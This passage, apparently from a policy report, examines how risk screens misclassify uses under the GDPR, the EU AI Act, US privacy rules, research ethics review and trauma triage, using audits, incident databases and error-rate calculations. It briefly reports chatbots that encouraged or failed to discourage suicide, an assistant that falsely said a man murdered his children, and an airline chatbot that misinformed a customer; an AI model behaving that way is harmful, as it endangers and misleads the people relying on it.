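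The "more than half" figure does not measure how often organisations missed a required DPIA. About two-thirds of the systems mainly served internal processes, and some of those probably needed no DPIA. The count also covers every type of risk assessment, from privacy tests to forms the organisations had designed themselves, so a system that passed an AI checklist counts as assessed even if it needed a DPIA and never got one. As a miss rate, the figure could therefore be too high or too low. The auditors also relied on what the organisations reported about themselves.

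The figure for high-risk systems is more worrying, because a third of the systems already identified as high-risk had not had the full assessment that should follow. There may be innocent reasons for this, since the AI Act's high-risk duties did not yet apply in 2024, and the 433 systems included 167 experiments and 141 that had already ended. But the GDPR did apply, and it makes no general exception for experiments with real people's data.

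A good screen loses much of its benefit when many of the uses it flags are never assessed. If a screen catches 80% of high-risk uses but a third of those it catches never get an assessment, only 53% of all high-risk uses are assessed. Raising the screen's sensitivity to 90% would increase that share to 60%, while assessing everything the original screen flags would increase it to 80%.

The Court of Audit also found signs that organisations had screened their systems wrongly, and concluded that they have an incentive to choose a low class. In a presentation of the results, van Noordt (2024) quoted one organisation that had rated relatively simple AI, and AI with no effect outside the organisation, as "minimal", and advanced image and text processing as "limited". The organisation added that "we expect we'll have to reclassify some systems" when it did the actual classification.

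This organisation had sorted its systems partly by how advanced the software was, but under the AI Act the tier depends on what the system is for, and most of the nine DPIA criteria are about the data and the people affected. A simple formula that ranks families for a benefit inspection can do more damage than an advanced model that transcribes meetings. The quotation is from one organisation, and the auditors didn't reclassify the systems to find out how many of the 433 labels were wrong.

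The clearest evidence of assessments that never started comes from an audit of cloud computing, which was not limited to AI or to DPIAs. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Dark clouds are looming* (2025) found that the central government had not made the mandatory risk assessments for two-thirds of its main cloud services. Ministries reported 1,588 services, and for 26% of them they did not know what type of cloud they were using. A ministry that doesn't know this will struggle to answer questions about where its data go and who can read them. Because the assessments were mandatory, badly worded screening questions are unlikely to have caused most of the gap.

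Audits that start from completed DPIAs give a much better impression. In December 2025 the Ministerie van Algemene Zaken (2025), the Dutch prime minister's department, told parliament that government auditors had sampled six of its DPIAs and found all six formally adopted and up to date. This is good evidence that the ministry maintains the DPIAs it has, but the sample could not include projects that should have had a DPIA and didn't, which is verification bias again. To find those projects, an auditor would have to check the entries without a DPIA in the ministry's record of processing activities, which the GDPR already requires.

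### Fines for skipped or inadequate DPIAs

Regulators' decisions confirm that organisations skip DPIAs, but they can't show how often, because regulators choose which cases to open. The published cases are still useful for seeing what kind of project gets through:

- Finland's data protection authority fined the water company Kymen Vesi €16,000 in 2020. It had tracked its employees' vehicles without a DPIA.
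- The Dutch authority fined the credit card company ICS €150,000 for introducing online identity checks, which affected about 1.5 million customers, without a DPIA.
- Sweden's authority fined the municipality of Skellefteå 200,000 kronor (about €20,000) in 2019, after a school had used facial recognition to record the attendance of 22 pupils. The municipality had looked at the risks, but the authority found its assessment inadequate and the use of the pupils' biometric data unlawful.

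The Finnish case is much like the employee monitoring example in the guidelines, which only just meets two criteria. ICS clearly needed a full assessment, given the number of customers and the identity documents involved. In Skellefteå, a better screen would not have helped, because the municipality did assess the project and went ahead based on a poor assessment.

A DPIA can also come too late. England launched its Covid-19 contact tracing programme in May 2020 without one, as the government conceded that July under threat of legal action. The programme collected health data from a large part of the population, so any of the thresholds above would have flagged it. Officials were in a hurry, but the law has no exemption for urgency. The Working Party also rejects delaying a DPIA because a project is still changing, and tells controllers to start early and update it as they go.

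All three fines were far below the €10 million ceiling. A fine like the one ICS paid may cost a large company less than delaying a launch, so the financial incentive to answer "yes" is weak unless customers or journalists also notice.

### Privacy threshold analyses in the United States

US federal agencies have a similar two-step system. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires a privacy impact assessment before an agency develops or buys technology that handles information about identifiable people. The Department of Homeland Security uses a short form called a privacy threshold analysis to decide whether a project needs one. Programme staff describe the project on the form, and the department's Privacy Office decides what the project must do next.

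Under the GDPR, the controller that wants to run the project also decides whether it needs a DPIA, though it should consult its data protection officer. At Homeland Security, an office outside the programme reads every form, including those that describe a project as harmless. The screening question there is also easier, because the answer depends mainly on whether the system handles identifiable information, not on how serious the risk is. Both features should reduce wrong answers, but they don't help when staff never submit a form or nobody enforces a decision.

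In 2023, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that Customs and Border Protection, Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the Secret Service had bought and used commercial data on the location of people's phones without the approved privacy impact assessment that the law and department policy required. The inspector general blamed weak controls in the three agencies and the Privacy Office's failure to follow or enforce its own policies.

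The review covered one type of data at three agencies, so it can't provide a miss rate for the whole department. The screening question was easy, because a record of where someone's phone has been is obviously sensitive. As with the Dutch systems rated high-risk but never assessed, a more carefully worded form would probably not have helped.

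## How much harm comes from uses the rules place in a low tier?

The letting agency's tenant-scoring tool clearly needs a DPIA, but it may not be high-risk under the AI Act. In a 2025 consultation, respondents said that Annex III does not clearly cover tenant screening, according to the European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). If they are right, an agency that puts the tool in a low tier has applied the rule correctly, but applicants the tool wrongly rejects get none of the high-risk safeguards.

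Nobody knows how much harm comes from low-tier uses. The closest evidence is in databases of reported AI incidents, which several teams have sorted into the Act's tiers. In the two counts with clear figures, 54% and about 69% of incidents fell outside the high-risk and prohibited tiers. These are shares of reported incidents, so they don't measure how much harm occurred.

### Incident counts by tier

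The larger count covers the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm and near harm involving AI. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident Overview* puts 5% of the database's incidents in the prohibited tier and 26% in the high-risk tier, leaving about 69% outside both.

A language model assigned these tiers. It reads the reports on each incident, picks labels and writes a short justification (Mylius 2025, *Scalable AI Incident Classification*). In spot checks, about 20% of its harm-severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points, but Mylius gives no such figure for tiers. According to the MIT page, the model agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. This is only weakly reassuring for tiers, since chance-corrected agreement was a little under 0.5 among the specialists who sorted German AI projects.

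The smaller, more careful count comes from *The Atlas of AI Incidents in Mobile Computing* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024), which took 54 uses of AI on mobile devices that had led to incidents in the same database. Two compliance experts classified each use and agreed on 90% of them, a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.83. GPT-4 had first rewritten each incident as a purpose, a capability, a user and so on, and these tidy descriptions probably made agreement easier.

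| | Sorted | Prohibited | High-risk | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | All incidents in the database | 5% | 26% | 69% |
| Bogucka and colleagues | 54 mobile uses | 9 (17%) | 16 (30%) | 29 (54%) |

An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classified 3% of incidents as prohibited and 35% as high-risk. The high-risk share may have fallen since then because reports about video, voice and image generators have multiplied, or because the classifier changed.

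A third project shows how hard it is to assign a tier from a news story. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) grouped about 265,000 reports into 54,386 incidents and gave each incident a tier. Experts first labelled 2,285 incidents, starting from a language model's suggestions, and agreed with a kappa of 0.74 across all their labels. The best model trained on those labels matched the experts' tier in only 54% of test cases, and the team used it to label the full set. Training raised that model's score on who caused the harm from 65% to 80%, but its score on the tier only from 51% to 54%. The news summaries probably lack the facts that determine the tier, above all the provider's intended purpose.

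Human coders also struggle with labels that depend on more than the visible harm. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), two people independently coded 150 of 1,331 child-related incidents. Their agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on how the AI had failed.

Even if every incident in a database were sorted correctly, we could not use it to calculate how often the rule has gaps. About half of the incidents in the MIT count were intentional, and the most common type of system was a deepfake video generator. Someone who clones a voice to commit fraud won't fill in a classification form, so many of these harms are as much a matter for criminal law as for the choice of tier.

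The counts also don't account for how many systems are in each tier. Suppose 15% of AI systems are high-risk, the top of the Commission's 2021 estimate. If they cause 26% of incidents and the other 85% of systems cause 69%, a high-risk system has on average about twice as many reported incidents as another system. If 5% of systems are high-risk, the bottom of the estimate, it has about seven times as many. If 31% are, the share found among the German projects, it has slightly fewer. The incident data therefore can't show whether the Act put the more dangerous uses in the higher tier.

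### Which harms reach the databases

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists what must happen before an incident can be counted: someone must notice the harm, recognise AI as the cause, keep a record and report it, and the database must pick up the report. Some incidents are lost at each step, and the losses compound. A shocking answer from a US chatbot is likely to be counted, whereas a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English is unlikely to be.

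Credit scoring is an Annex III use, so this filter removes high-risk harm from the count and inflates the low-tier share. But chatbot conversations are private, and much of the harm from them also goes unreported, which lowers that share. It is not known which effect is larger.

Companies rarely reveal their own failures. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 incidents and found that outsiders, such as journalists, users, researchers and regulators, had detected 95% of them. Companies probably fixed some of the unreported failures before anyone else noticed.

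Counting incidents also hides their size. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm in a US user, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, apparently mostly because three of them each summarised many cases. One of those three was based on an OpenAI statement about its users, but in a count by tier it counts the same as an entry about a single fake video.

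The Act's own reporting duties won't correct this, because they cover only high-risk systems and general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most powerful ones. The provider of a low-tier companion app that runs on a smaller model has no duty to report harm. Because of the same verification bias, official statistics will include little low-tier harm, however much occurs.

### Companion chatbots

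Companion chatbots, which play a friend, partner or confidant, are the clearest candidates for a higher tier. Several people, many of them teenagers, killed themselves after confiding in chatbots, often over thousands of messages. Their families' lawsuits allege that the products lacked adequate safeguards. Annex III has no entry for such products, so for most of them the only requirement is to tell users that they are talking to a machine.

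The European Commission has several arguments for leaving chatbots in a low tier. The EU's AI Act already bans systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities. A chatbot that recognises emotions can be high-risk under the biometrics heading, and one sold to treat depression is a medical device. Data protection law and the Digital Services Act impose further duties.

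These rules leave out the ordinary companion app, which claims no medical purpose and does not try to manipulate anyone. The bans work mostly after the fact, since a regulator has to show that significant harm has occurred or is likely. Disclosure does little for a lonely teenager who already knows that the companion is software. High-risk duties would make the maker look for such harms before launch and document what it did about them.

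A better objection is that the higher tier would address only part of the problem. An Annex III entry for companions would cover an app such as Replika but could leave out general assistants, which their makers sell for writing and research. People confide in those assistants too, and a conversation about suicide may go the same way in both. Human oversight, another high-risk duty, is also awkward when it means that strangers read intimate messages. Even so, the case for listing products sold as companions seems strong, because the maker states the purpose openly and the possible harm is death.

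### Assistants that give health or legal advice

General assistants are harder to place in a risk tier, and their errors can sound authoritative. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) mentions a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT about himself and read that he had murdered his children, and a passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot misinformed about refunds. Annex III covers AI that helps judges interpret the law, but not an assistant that explains the law to a tenant facing eviction, who is less likely than a judge to spot a mistake.

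If the high-risk tier included every assistant that can discuss law or medicine, it would include almost all assistants, even those that people use mainly to write emails. The tier would then do little to separate riskier assistants from safer ones. The most powerful models behind these assistants are also already subject to separate requirements, including incident reporting.

Li and colleagues add that making assistants more accurate can lead users to trust them blindly. Suppose an assistant's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, but the share of users who check its answers falls from 60% to 10%. Unchecked errors then rise from 4% of answers to 4.5%. The argument is conceptual, and nobody has shown that checking drops this sharply. Still, it gives reason to doubt that the accuracy requirements for high-risk uses would fix the problem. Placing duties on the underlying model seems to suit this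 problem better than assigning a tier to each use.

### The Commission's first review of the lists

The Commission published its first yearly review of Annex III and the list of prohibited practices on 20 May 2026. It proposed no change to Annex III and identified one possible gap in the prohibitions, for AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

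| Suggested or examined | The Commission's answer |
|---|---|
| Therapy and companion chatbots | Monitor closely |
| Tenant screening; access to telecoms and utilities | Monitor, and clarify some cases in guidelines |
| Political disinformation | Monitor; other rules already cover part of it |
| Debt collection | Monitor |
| Decisions on driving and firearms licences | Scant evidence; monitor |
| Software for independent learning | In most cases, less risky than the listed uses |
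| Sexual deepfakes | Possible gap in the prohibitions |

The Commission and most member states thought it was too early to change the list, because the high-risk duties had not started and nobody could say whether the list worked. That is reasonable, but lawmakers have since postponed the duties to December 2027, so the same argument can be made again at the next review, due in 2026.

The evidence was also thin. Around 20% of the 547 respondents to the consultation wanted changes to Annex III. The Commission counted anyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the list, so the remaining 80% does not measure support.

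The Commission also sorted 3,791 incidents, reported between January 2024 and May 2025, from a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. It gave only rough shares because the summaries were so short:

- Almost half fell outside the Act or were adequately covered by other EU law.
- About 10% involved regulated products, mainly medical devices and self-driving vehicles.
- About 20% were relevant to the prohibitions.
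- About 10% fell under an Annex III heading, though a "considerable number" of these matched no listed use.

So at most a fifth of the incidents involved systems in the high-risk tier. The Commission noted that it had found no incidents involving learning software. But a monitor that relies on press reports would miss slow harm to pupils, so the lack of recorded incidents is weak evidence that the software is safe.

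Even if the Commission is convinced that a use should be listed in Annex III, it can add the use by itself only if it falls within one of the eight existing areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. Most companion chatbots fit none of the areas, so listing them would probably take new legislation. The Commission does not have to review the areas until August 2028.

According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the ban on sexual deepfakes came from the Council's negotiating position of March 2026 and a parallel proposal from the Parliament, and was not in the Commission's draft. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026), two years and four months after the AI Act entered into force.

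### When a correct tier goes out of date

A system that was classified correctly at first can also move to a different tier later. The appliedAI Institute advises startups to keep reviewing a product's classification for as long as the product exists, because new features and new settings can change its tier.

Suppose the maker of a text-only companion app adds voice calls and software that infers the user's mood from tone of voice. The maker then has to classify the app again, because Annex III lists emotion recognition from biometric data. But if teenagers start using an app built for adults, its tier stays the same even though the likely harm grows.

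Customers can change the purpose too, as in the example of the supermarket's roster tool. A school might buy a language app meant for independent learners and use its scores to decide which class each pupil enters. Assessing what level of education someone should receive is a listed use. Under Article 25, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on all the duties of a high-risk system's provider if it:

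- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk; or
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

The app's maker then stops being the provider of that system, and the school has to produce the risk management and technical documentation for software it did not write. Most schools would do better to stop using the scores this way.

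Article 25 does not cover changes that private users make, because the Act does not treat someone who uses AI for personal reasons as a deployer. When a teenager starts using a homework assistant as a confidant, the new purpose isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses anyway, and nobody takes on new duties.

### Fixed lists or case-by-case assessment

The argument against fixed lists is that risk depends on who uses a system, how many people it reaches and what happens when it fails, but a list covers only the purposes lawmakers thought of. Providers of unlisted systems never have to estimate how likely or severe the harm might be. Deepfake apps spread without any change to the list, and the tenant and the judge are protected differently even when a system gives them the same legal answer.

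Defenders of lists reply that someone has to make the case-by-case assessment, and it would usually be the provider. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, call the likely result "risk hacking", in which providers choose measurements that produce a low tier. They note that the EU has published no method for calculating risk, which makes this easier. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one of every 100,000 conversations and has 10 million conversations a week. Its provider could accurately report either a probability of 0.001% or 100 dangerous answers a week.

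Open assessments are also less predictable than lists. When people used a decision tree that began with a broad question about significant harm, their agreement on hard cases was barely better than chance. Even an imperfect list is more useful to a company that wants to know its duties before investing in a product.

Providers can manipulate classification under a list too, by rewording the intended purpose. An open test gives them more room to do this because they also weigh the harm. US agencies used similar discretion to waive the high-impact label for a fifth of the uses they had presumed or designated high-impact, though these waivers were not necessarily wrong.

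The GDPR's DPIA rules back their lists with an open test. For the AI Act, Gasiola and colleagues favour weighing severity first, and warn against letting providers and deployers choose the method. Under a severity-first test, a companion chatbot would probably reach the high tier because of the suicides, no matter how many of its conversations end well.

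## Which question designs let fewer risky uses through?

Whether a law uses a fixed list or an open test, someone has to turn it into questions a busy person can answer. Researchers have rarely compared one set of questions with another. The closest to a controlled test was in US research ethics, where ten universities checked a web form against their own ethics committees.

In the US, ethics committees called institutional review boards (IRBs) handle studies on people at three levels. The full board discusses the riskiest studies, minimal-risk studies can get a quicker "expedited" review, and "exempt" studies, such as most anonymous surveys, need little or no review. Exempt is the low tier, so wrongly passing a study as exempt is like missing a high-risk AI use.

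### The exempt wizard pilot

The Federal Demonstration Partnership, through which federal agencies and research institutions try to reduce paperwork, ran the test from 2014 to 2017. Its "wizard" was a series of questions that closely followed the decision charts of the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the federal regulator. The universities put 542 case studies through the wizard, and their IRBs independently judged the same studies. Investigators needed less than 15 minutes on average to complete the wizard, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research*.

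The wizard gave a result for fewer than half of the studies:

| What happened | Studies |
|---|---|
| Flagged for possible human review, for example because of children, prisoners or a teacher studying their own students | about 158 (29%) |
| Flagged because the answers about "research" or "human subjects" looked wrong | 120 (22%) |
| Fully processed | 264 (49%) |

Of the 264, about 214 (81%) got the same result from the wizard and the IRB. The partnership reviewed the other 50 or so. In at least 10, the university had stricter rules than the federal ones, and in up to 23, the investigator had misunderstood the exempt categories. Counting all 33 as agreements gives a more favorable figure of 94%.

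The first adjustment is fair because the wizard applied federal rules and shouldn't be marked wrong because of a local one. The second is much harder to defend because investigators will keep misunderstanding the categories, and a form that leads them to a wrong answer has failed at its main job. With only the first adjustment, agreement is about 85%.

The direction of the disagreements matters most for a risk screen, but the published figures don't include it. The 40 disagreements that local rules don't explain could all be cases where the wizard was overcautious, or they could all be studies it wrongly passed as exempt, which would make 15% of the processed studies misses. Errors in both directions are common when investigators choose the review level themselves, as an IRB supervisor at a Philadelphia hospital describes in *Suggestions for improving exempt determinations by IRBs*. One sign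 of real misses is the partnership's finding that the wizard did not screen well enough for sensitive information, such as reports of crime or drug abuse, in studies that could identify the people concerned.

The IRBs are an imperfect reference standard too. Loe, Winkelman and Robertson (2016), in *An Assessment of the Human Subjects Protection Review Process for Exempt Research*, examined the policies of the top 50 US research institutions and found a pattern of "over-compliance", in which universities put exempt studies through the same process as riskier ones. *Applying the institutional review board data repository approach to manage ethical considerations* summarises studies from 2007 and 2013 in which researchers sent an identical proposal to several IRBs and the boards asked for different types of review.

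Hall, Feske and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Quality and Performance of Institutional Review Boards*, used the OHRP charts to check the review levels that IRBs had assigned to 313 protocols. The level was right for 97.8% of the 140 protocols sent to the full board and 93.8% of the 113 expedited ones. But 10 of the 60 exempt protocols should have been reviewed, four of them by the full board.

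The 16.7% is the share of passed protocols that should not have passed, and it is one of the few direct measurements of this error. With only 60 protocols, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 28%. The pilot used board decisions to check the charts, while Hall and colleagues used the charts to check board decisions, and both studies found considerable disagreement. If the pilot's IRBs wrongly exempted studies as often as the boards that Hall and colleagues checked, some of the 214 agreements could be cases where the wizard and the board made the same mistake.

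### How the partnership redesigned the wizard

The partnership moved every question that could rule out a study to the beginning. In a live demonstration, an investigator learned in under four minutes that their project was unsuitable. The new order mostly saves time, since a truthful person gets the same result either way. It may also make people slightly more honest, because they have put in less effort when they reach the awkward question. But it also shows them exactly which answers lead to a review.

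The new version also covers only surveys, questionnaires, interviews, classroom research and existing data, and sends the other exempt categories to the IRB. The form can't wrongly pass studies it no longer covers, so this should reduce misses even if people's answers don't improve. But the remaining studies are easier to judge, so later results are hard to compare with the original 81%.

New questions cover drug and alcohol use, explicit sexual behaviour, mental illness, crime, immigration status and personal finances. A study that collects information on any of these along with identifying data goes to the IRB. This was the only change aimed at a fault that had clearly let risky studies through.

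Finally, the partnership kept the legal terms "research" and "human subjects" but explained each by contrast. For example, the form now distinguishes observation from interaction with a person, and it lists things that don't count as research, such as a report on a single case.

A second trial compared the new wizard with the judgment of IRB staff. Temple University's *IRB Wizard* lists Harvard, New York University and the University of Michigan among the participants. Nobody seems to have published the results. Investigators had to copy an ID from the wizard into their IRB application, so staff in this trial may also have leaned towards the wizard's answer, unless the universities hid it from them.

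Universities have adopted the approach anyway. UC Irvine's *Exempt Self-Determination & UROP* lets researchers exempt their own studies in four categories, with a long list of exceptions such as medical records, recruitment of children or prisoners, and a team member's financial interest. Nearly all the exceptions depend on plain facts. Some are crude. For example, research abroad goes to the IRB even if it is an anonymous survey of Canadian professors about their teaching. Such false alarms are deliberate, and they do little harm if the reviewer can clear them quickly.

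### Two readers instead of one

The effect of adding a second reader depends on what happens when the two readers disagree. Suppose each reader flags 80% of risky uses and clears 90% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. If either reader can send a use to full review, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of risky uses get through, and 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of harmless uses are cleared. If both must agree before a review starts, 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% of risky uses get through, and 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99% of harmless uses are cleared.

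For 1,000 uses, of which 150 are high-risk:

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed uses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 80% | 90% | 30 | 85 |
| Either reader can escalate | 96% | 81% | 6 | 162 |
| Both must agree to escalate | 64% | 99% | 54 | 9 |
| Majority of three | 90% | 97% | 16 | 24 |

The either-reader rule adds about three false alarms for each extra risky use it catches, compared with five or six for the instruction "if unsure, answer high" in the earlier example, but it requires more reading. The majority rule produces fewer false alarms and misses fewer risky uses than a single reader, and the third person only has to read the 200 or so files on which the first two disagree.

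An organisation can end up with the both-must-agree rule without choosing it. Legal teams are short of time, so they double-check only the uses that the form rated "high", and their reviews can then only lower a rating. On these numbers, that practice raises the misses from 30 to 54, while the compliance report shows fewer unnecessary reviews. To get the benefit of the either-reader rule, the second reader would need to check the 795 passes instead.

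Some universities have staff review every self-assessment. The University of Oregon's *Exempt Self Assessment Tool Instructions* let researchers assess their own studies, but nobody may start until the compliance office has confirmed the exemption. Because staff make the decision, the process catches risky studies about as reliably as they do, and the form mainly gives them better information. OHRP's *Exempt Research Determination FAQs* recommends against letting investigators exempt their own studies because of the potential conflict of interest. However, the results of Hall and colleagues suggest that review boards without that conflict still make many mistakes.

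The 96% figure also depends on the assumption that the two readers miss cases independently. If the description leaves out the decisive fact in one high-risk use in ten, neither reader can catch those 15 uses. To reach 80% overall, each reader must catch 120 of the other 135. Together they would then catch about 133, a sensitivity of 89%, and miss 17 instead of 6.

More generally, if each reader misses a share *m* of the risky uses and the correlation between their misses is *r*, both miss

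*m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*).

With *m* = 0.2, the pair's sensitivity is 96% when *r* is 0, 88% when *r* is 0.5, and 80% when *r* is 1, which is no better than one reader alone.

People who screen AI uses probably share many blind spots, such as the assumption, common in Hanif and colleagues' experiment, that a helpful system won't seriously violate anyone's rights. Two product managers from one team would also rely on the same sales pitch. A second reader from another department helps more than one from the same team, and a reader with a different source of facts helps most, such as the administrator who configured the tool or a recruiter who uses it every day. This advice is based on the formula, since no study seems to have measured how strongly screeners' errors correlate.

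### Facts or legal conclusions

The wizard's 120 anomalies are the best available evidence on wording. Two legal terms caused problems in more than a fifth of the studies, even though the people answering were professional researchers. Employees in Schnitzer and colleagues' study had similar trouble with "safety component". Both studies show that legal terms cause errors, but neither compared them with factual questions to see whether those cause fewer.

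The argument for factual questions is that applicants know the facts. NC State's *Exemption Determination Request* (2025) breaks down the legal idea of "generalizable knowledge" into a question most people can answer without a lawyer: "Do you want your findings to help people outside of your specific study?" It gives examples, such as publishing the results or using them to develop a better product.

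Another question on the same form asks whether the study answers a specific question using a plan grounded in theory and informed by other people's findings. Survey designers avoid asking several things at once because someone who answers "no" may be denying only one of them. A student with a clear plan but no theory could answer "no" and accidentally leave the regulated category.

The University of Wisconsin-Madison has a form for separating research from internal quality improvement. *Questions from UW-Madison's QI/Program Evaluation Tool* includes both questions of judgement and questions of fact. One question is whether the project is a systematic investigation intended to contribute to generalisable knowledge, with examples such as testing a hypothesis or randomising subjects. Others are whether several sites take part and whether anyone will publish or present the results outside the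 institution. People know whether they plan to publish, but publication is only a proxy for research, since a hospital can publish an ordinary improvement project and a real study can remain unpublished.

The main argument against factual questions is that they move the legal judgment from the applicant to the form's author. Every applicant benefits if the author translates the law correctly, but they all make the same mistake if the author gets it wrong. The author also has to update the questions when the law changes. A form that paraphrased the AI Act's "safety component" in 2025 has been out of date since July 2026, while one that quoted the term and left applicants to look it up would have needed no change.

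On balance, asking officials for facts is better than asking them for legal conclusions. An official can argue either way about whether an AI score is "a principal basis" for a decision, but a reviewer can check a reported count of the applications staff read in full. If the interpretation of the rule later changes, a lawyer can apply the new one to recorded facts but can do little with a recorded "no".

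### When the applicant isn't sure

Many forms offer only "yes" and "no", so a person in doubt usually picks the answer that lets the project continue. A small change of wording can send doubtful cases to review instead. *Is it a study or not* describes a US ethics board's decision tree for existing data, which asks whether the data come from people who "are or may be still living". Someone who doesn't know whether a patient from 1970 is alive can truthfully answer only "yes", so the study goes to the board.

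Treating doubt as "high" can catch far more high-risk systems, with some false alarms, according to the earlier calculation on appliedAI's list of systems. The benefit is calculated rather than observed in an experiment, and it depends on people continuing to admit their doubts. Once a team learns that "not sure" means three weeks with the legal department, some of its members will claim to be sure. Asking whether something "may" be true discourages this better than a separate "not sure" box, because to answer "no" the applicant has to deny a possibility and not just a fact.

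Making it easier to admit doubt would also help. An answer of "not sure" could lead to a ten-minute call with someone who knows the rule. The form should book the call automatically, since few users in Schnitzer and colleagues' study opened an expert's contact details. A blank answer should also count as "not sure", or the least careful applicants will get the lowest risk ratings.

### Examples beside definitions

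Definitions alone rarely help with a word that people think they already know. The redesigned wizard's contrasts are a sensible answer because people usually struggle with borderline cases. An interview is clearly an "interaction", but it is harder to classify a study in which a researcher watches people in a waiting room and then asks one of them a question.

The University of Wisconsin-Madison IRB's *Updated QI/Program Evaluation Self-Certification Tool* (2026) also added guidance on how to choose the right response to each question, 13 years after the tool's first release. *Self-certification Tool Formalizes Process to Decide Between QI and Research* (2017) reports that a few people misread the questions and classified research as quality improvement. Another office stopped those projects, and the IRB then looked for the question that had misled people.

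IRB submissions, which had taken up a full-time reviewer, fell by 30% in the Wisconsin tool's first year and by another 30% in its second. The drop measures work saved, and submissions would also fall if the form let through research that needed review. The "few" cases reported are only those that another office caught. The University of Wisconsin-Madison IRB is now refining a second tool with feedback from volunteers, which will show whether they find the questions clear. But people can find a form helpful and still get the wrong tier, as participants in Hanif and colleagues' study did.

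Examples in a screening question can let risky uses through, because people tend to compare their project only with the examples. If a list mentions only CV ranking, the maker of an interview-scoring tool may answer "no". Examples of harmless uses are even riskier, because a hurried reader will interpret them too broadly. A pair of examples that differ in one respect, such as "sorts applications by the date they arrived" and "sorts applications by how well they match the job", is safer than a list. No study in this field has measured accuracy with and without examples, so the case for using them rests on observation and common sense.

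### Totals or single triggers

A form can add up points, as Canada's impact assessment does, or send a use to review on any single "yes". The reviewers' checklist in UMass Boston's *Worksheet* (2025) works the second way. Its first section includes items such as prisoners and FDA-regulated studies, and one tick there means the research is not exempt.

Single triggers prevent a low total score from masking one very serious feature, but their false alarms accumulate. If ten questions each wrongly flag 3% of harmless uses, independently of one another, the form flags 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%, of harmless uses. Adding a question can raise sensitivity and never lowers it, but it also adds false alarms.

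Ambulance services have studied this trade-off with far more data than any AI office. Paramedics use a short list of criteria to decide whether a full trauma team should be waiting or whether an injured patient should go straight to a specialist trauma centre. Doctors later score the injuries, and a score above 15 counts as severe. The score doesn't depend on the paramedics' answers, so it is a usable reference standard, though an imperfect one because it measures how bad the injuries were, not whether the patient needed urgent treatment.

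### How many false alarms trauma care accepts

Trauma specialists set targets for both misses and false alarms, with stricter targets for misses. The American College of Surgeons recommends keeping misses to at most 5% and the Dutch health care institute to at most 10%, according to *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei*. The American College of Surgeons accepts false alarms of up to 35%. Norway's targets are under 5% for misses and under 50% for false alarms.

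Suppose 100 severely injured patients arrive and the hospital meets the 5% target exactly, so 95 get a trauma team and five do not. If 35% of the team's call-outs are false alarms, there will be about 51 false alarms, or ten for each missed patient. At Norway's 50%, there will be 95, or 19 for each missed patient. AI rules contain no comparable figure, so each organisation sets its own ratio, usually without noticing.

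According to the Taipei study, no trauma system that includes all hospitals currently meets the targets for missed cases while keeping false alarms at an acceptable rate. *Accuracy and influencing factors of the Field Triage Decision Scheme* summarizes earlier work that found the US criteria had 85.8% sensitivity and 68.7% specificity, and cites a review of 21 studies whose miss rates ranged from 1% to 71.9%.

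Part of that range comes from using different denominators. A Swedish evaluation, *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation of the new national trauma team*, found 50 severely injured patients who had not received a full trauma team under the old criteria. They made up 4.8% of the 1,037 patients without a full team (the miss share among passes), which is within a 5% target, but 54% of the 93 severely injured patients (the miss rate). Under the new criteria, the miss share among passes rose to 7.1% and the miss rate fell to 49%, though neither change was statistically clear.

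The false alarm rate also depends on which group is the denominator. In Ontario, Canada, 12.3% of patients with minor injuries went to a trauma centre, but 52.9% of patients at trauma centres had minor injuries. Both figures come from the same 28,494 people, in Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues (2026), *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update*.

#### What each trigger costs

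The Norwegian trauma criteria come in four groups: vital signs, visible injuries, how the accident happened, and patient factors such as age over 60 or blood-thinning medicine. One criterion from the first three groups is enough to call the trauma team, but a patient factor alone is not. Buljo, Thorsen and Geisner (2026), in *Evaluation of the trauma criteria from the Norwegian national trauma plan*, reviewed the ambulance records of 2,508 patients at one hospital, 384 of them severely injured. The criteria missed 44 of the severely injured patients (11.5%), mostly older people and people with head injuries, and 33 of those missed met a patient factor.

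If patient factors alone had been enough to call out the team, the misses would have fallen to 11 (2.9%), well inside the national target. False alarms would have risen from 1,462 to 1,685, but their share of call-outs only from 81.1% to 81.9%. These figures are recalculated from old records, and the real increase in false alarms would probably be larger because some older people with minor injuries never enter the hospital's registry. Another Norwegian hospital did see more false alarms when it let patient factors trigger a call-out.

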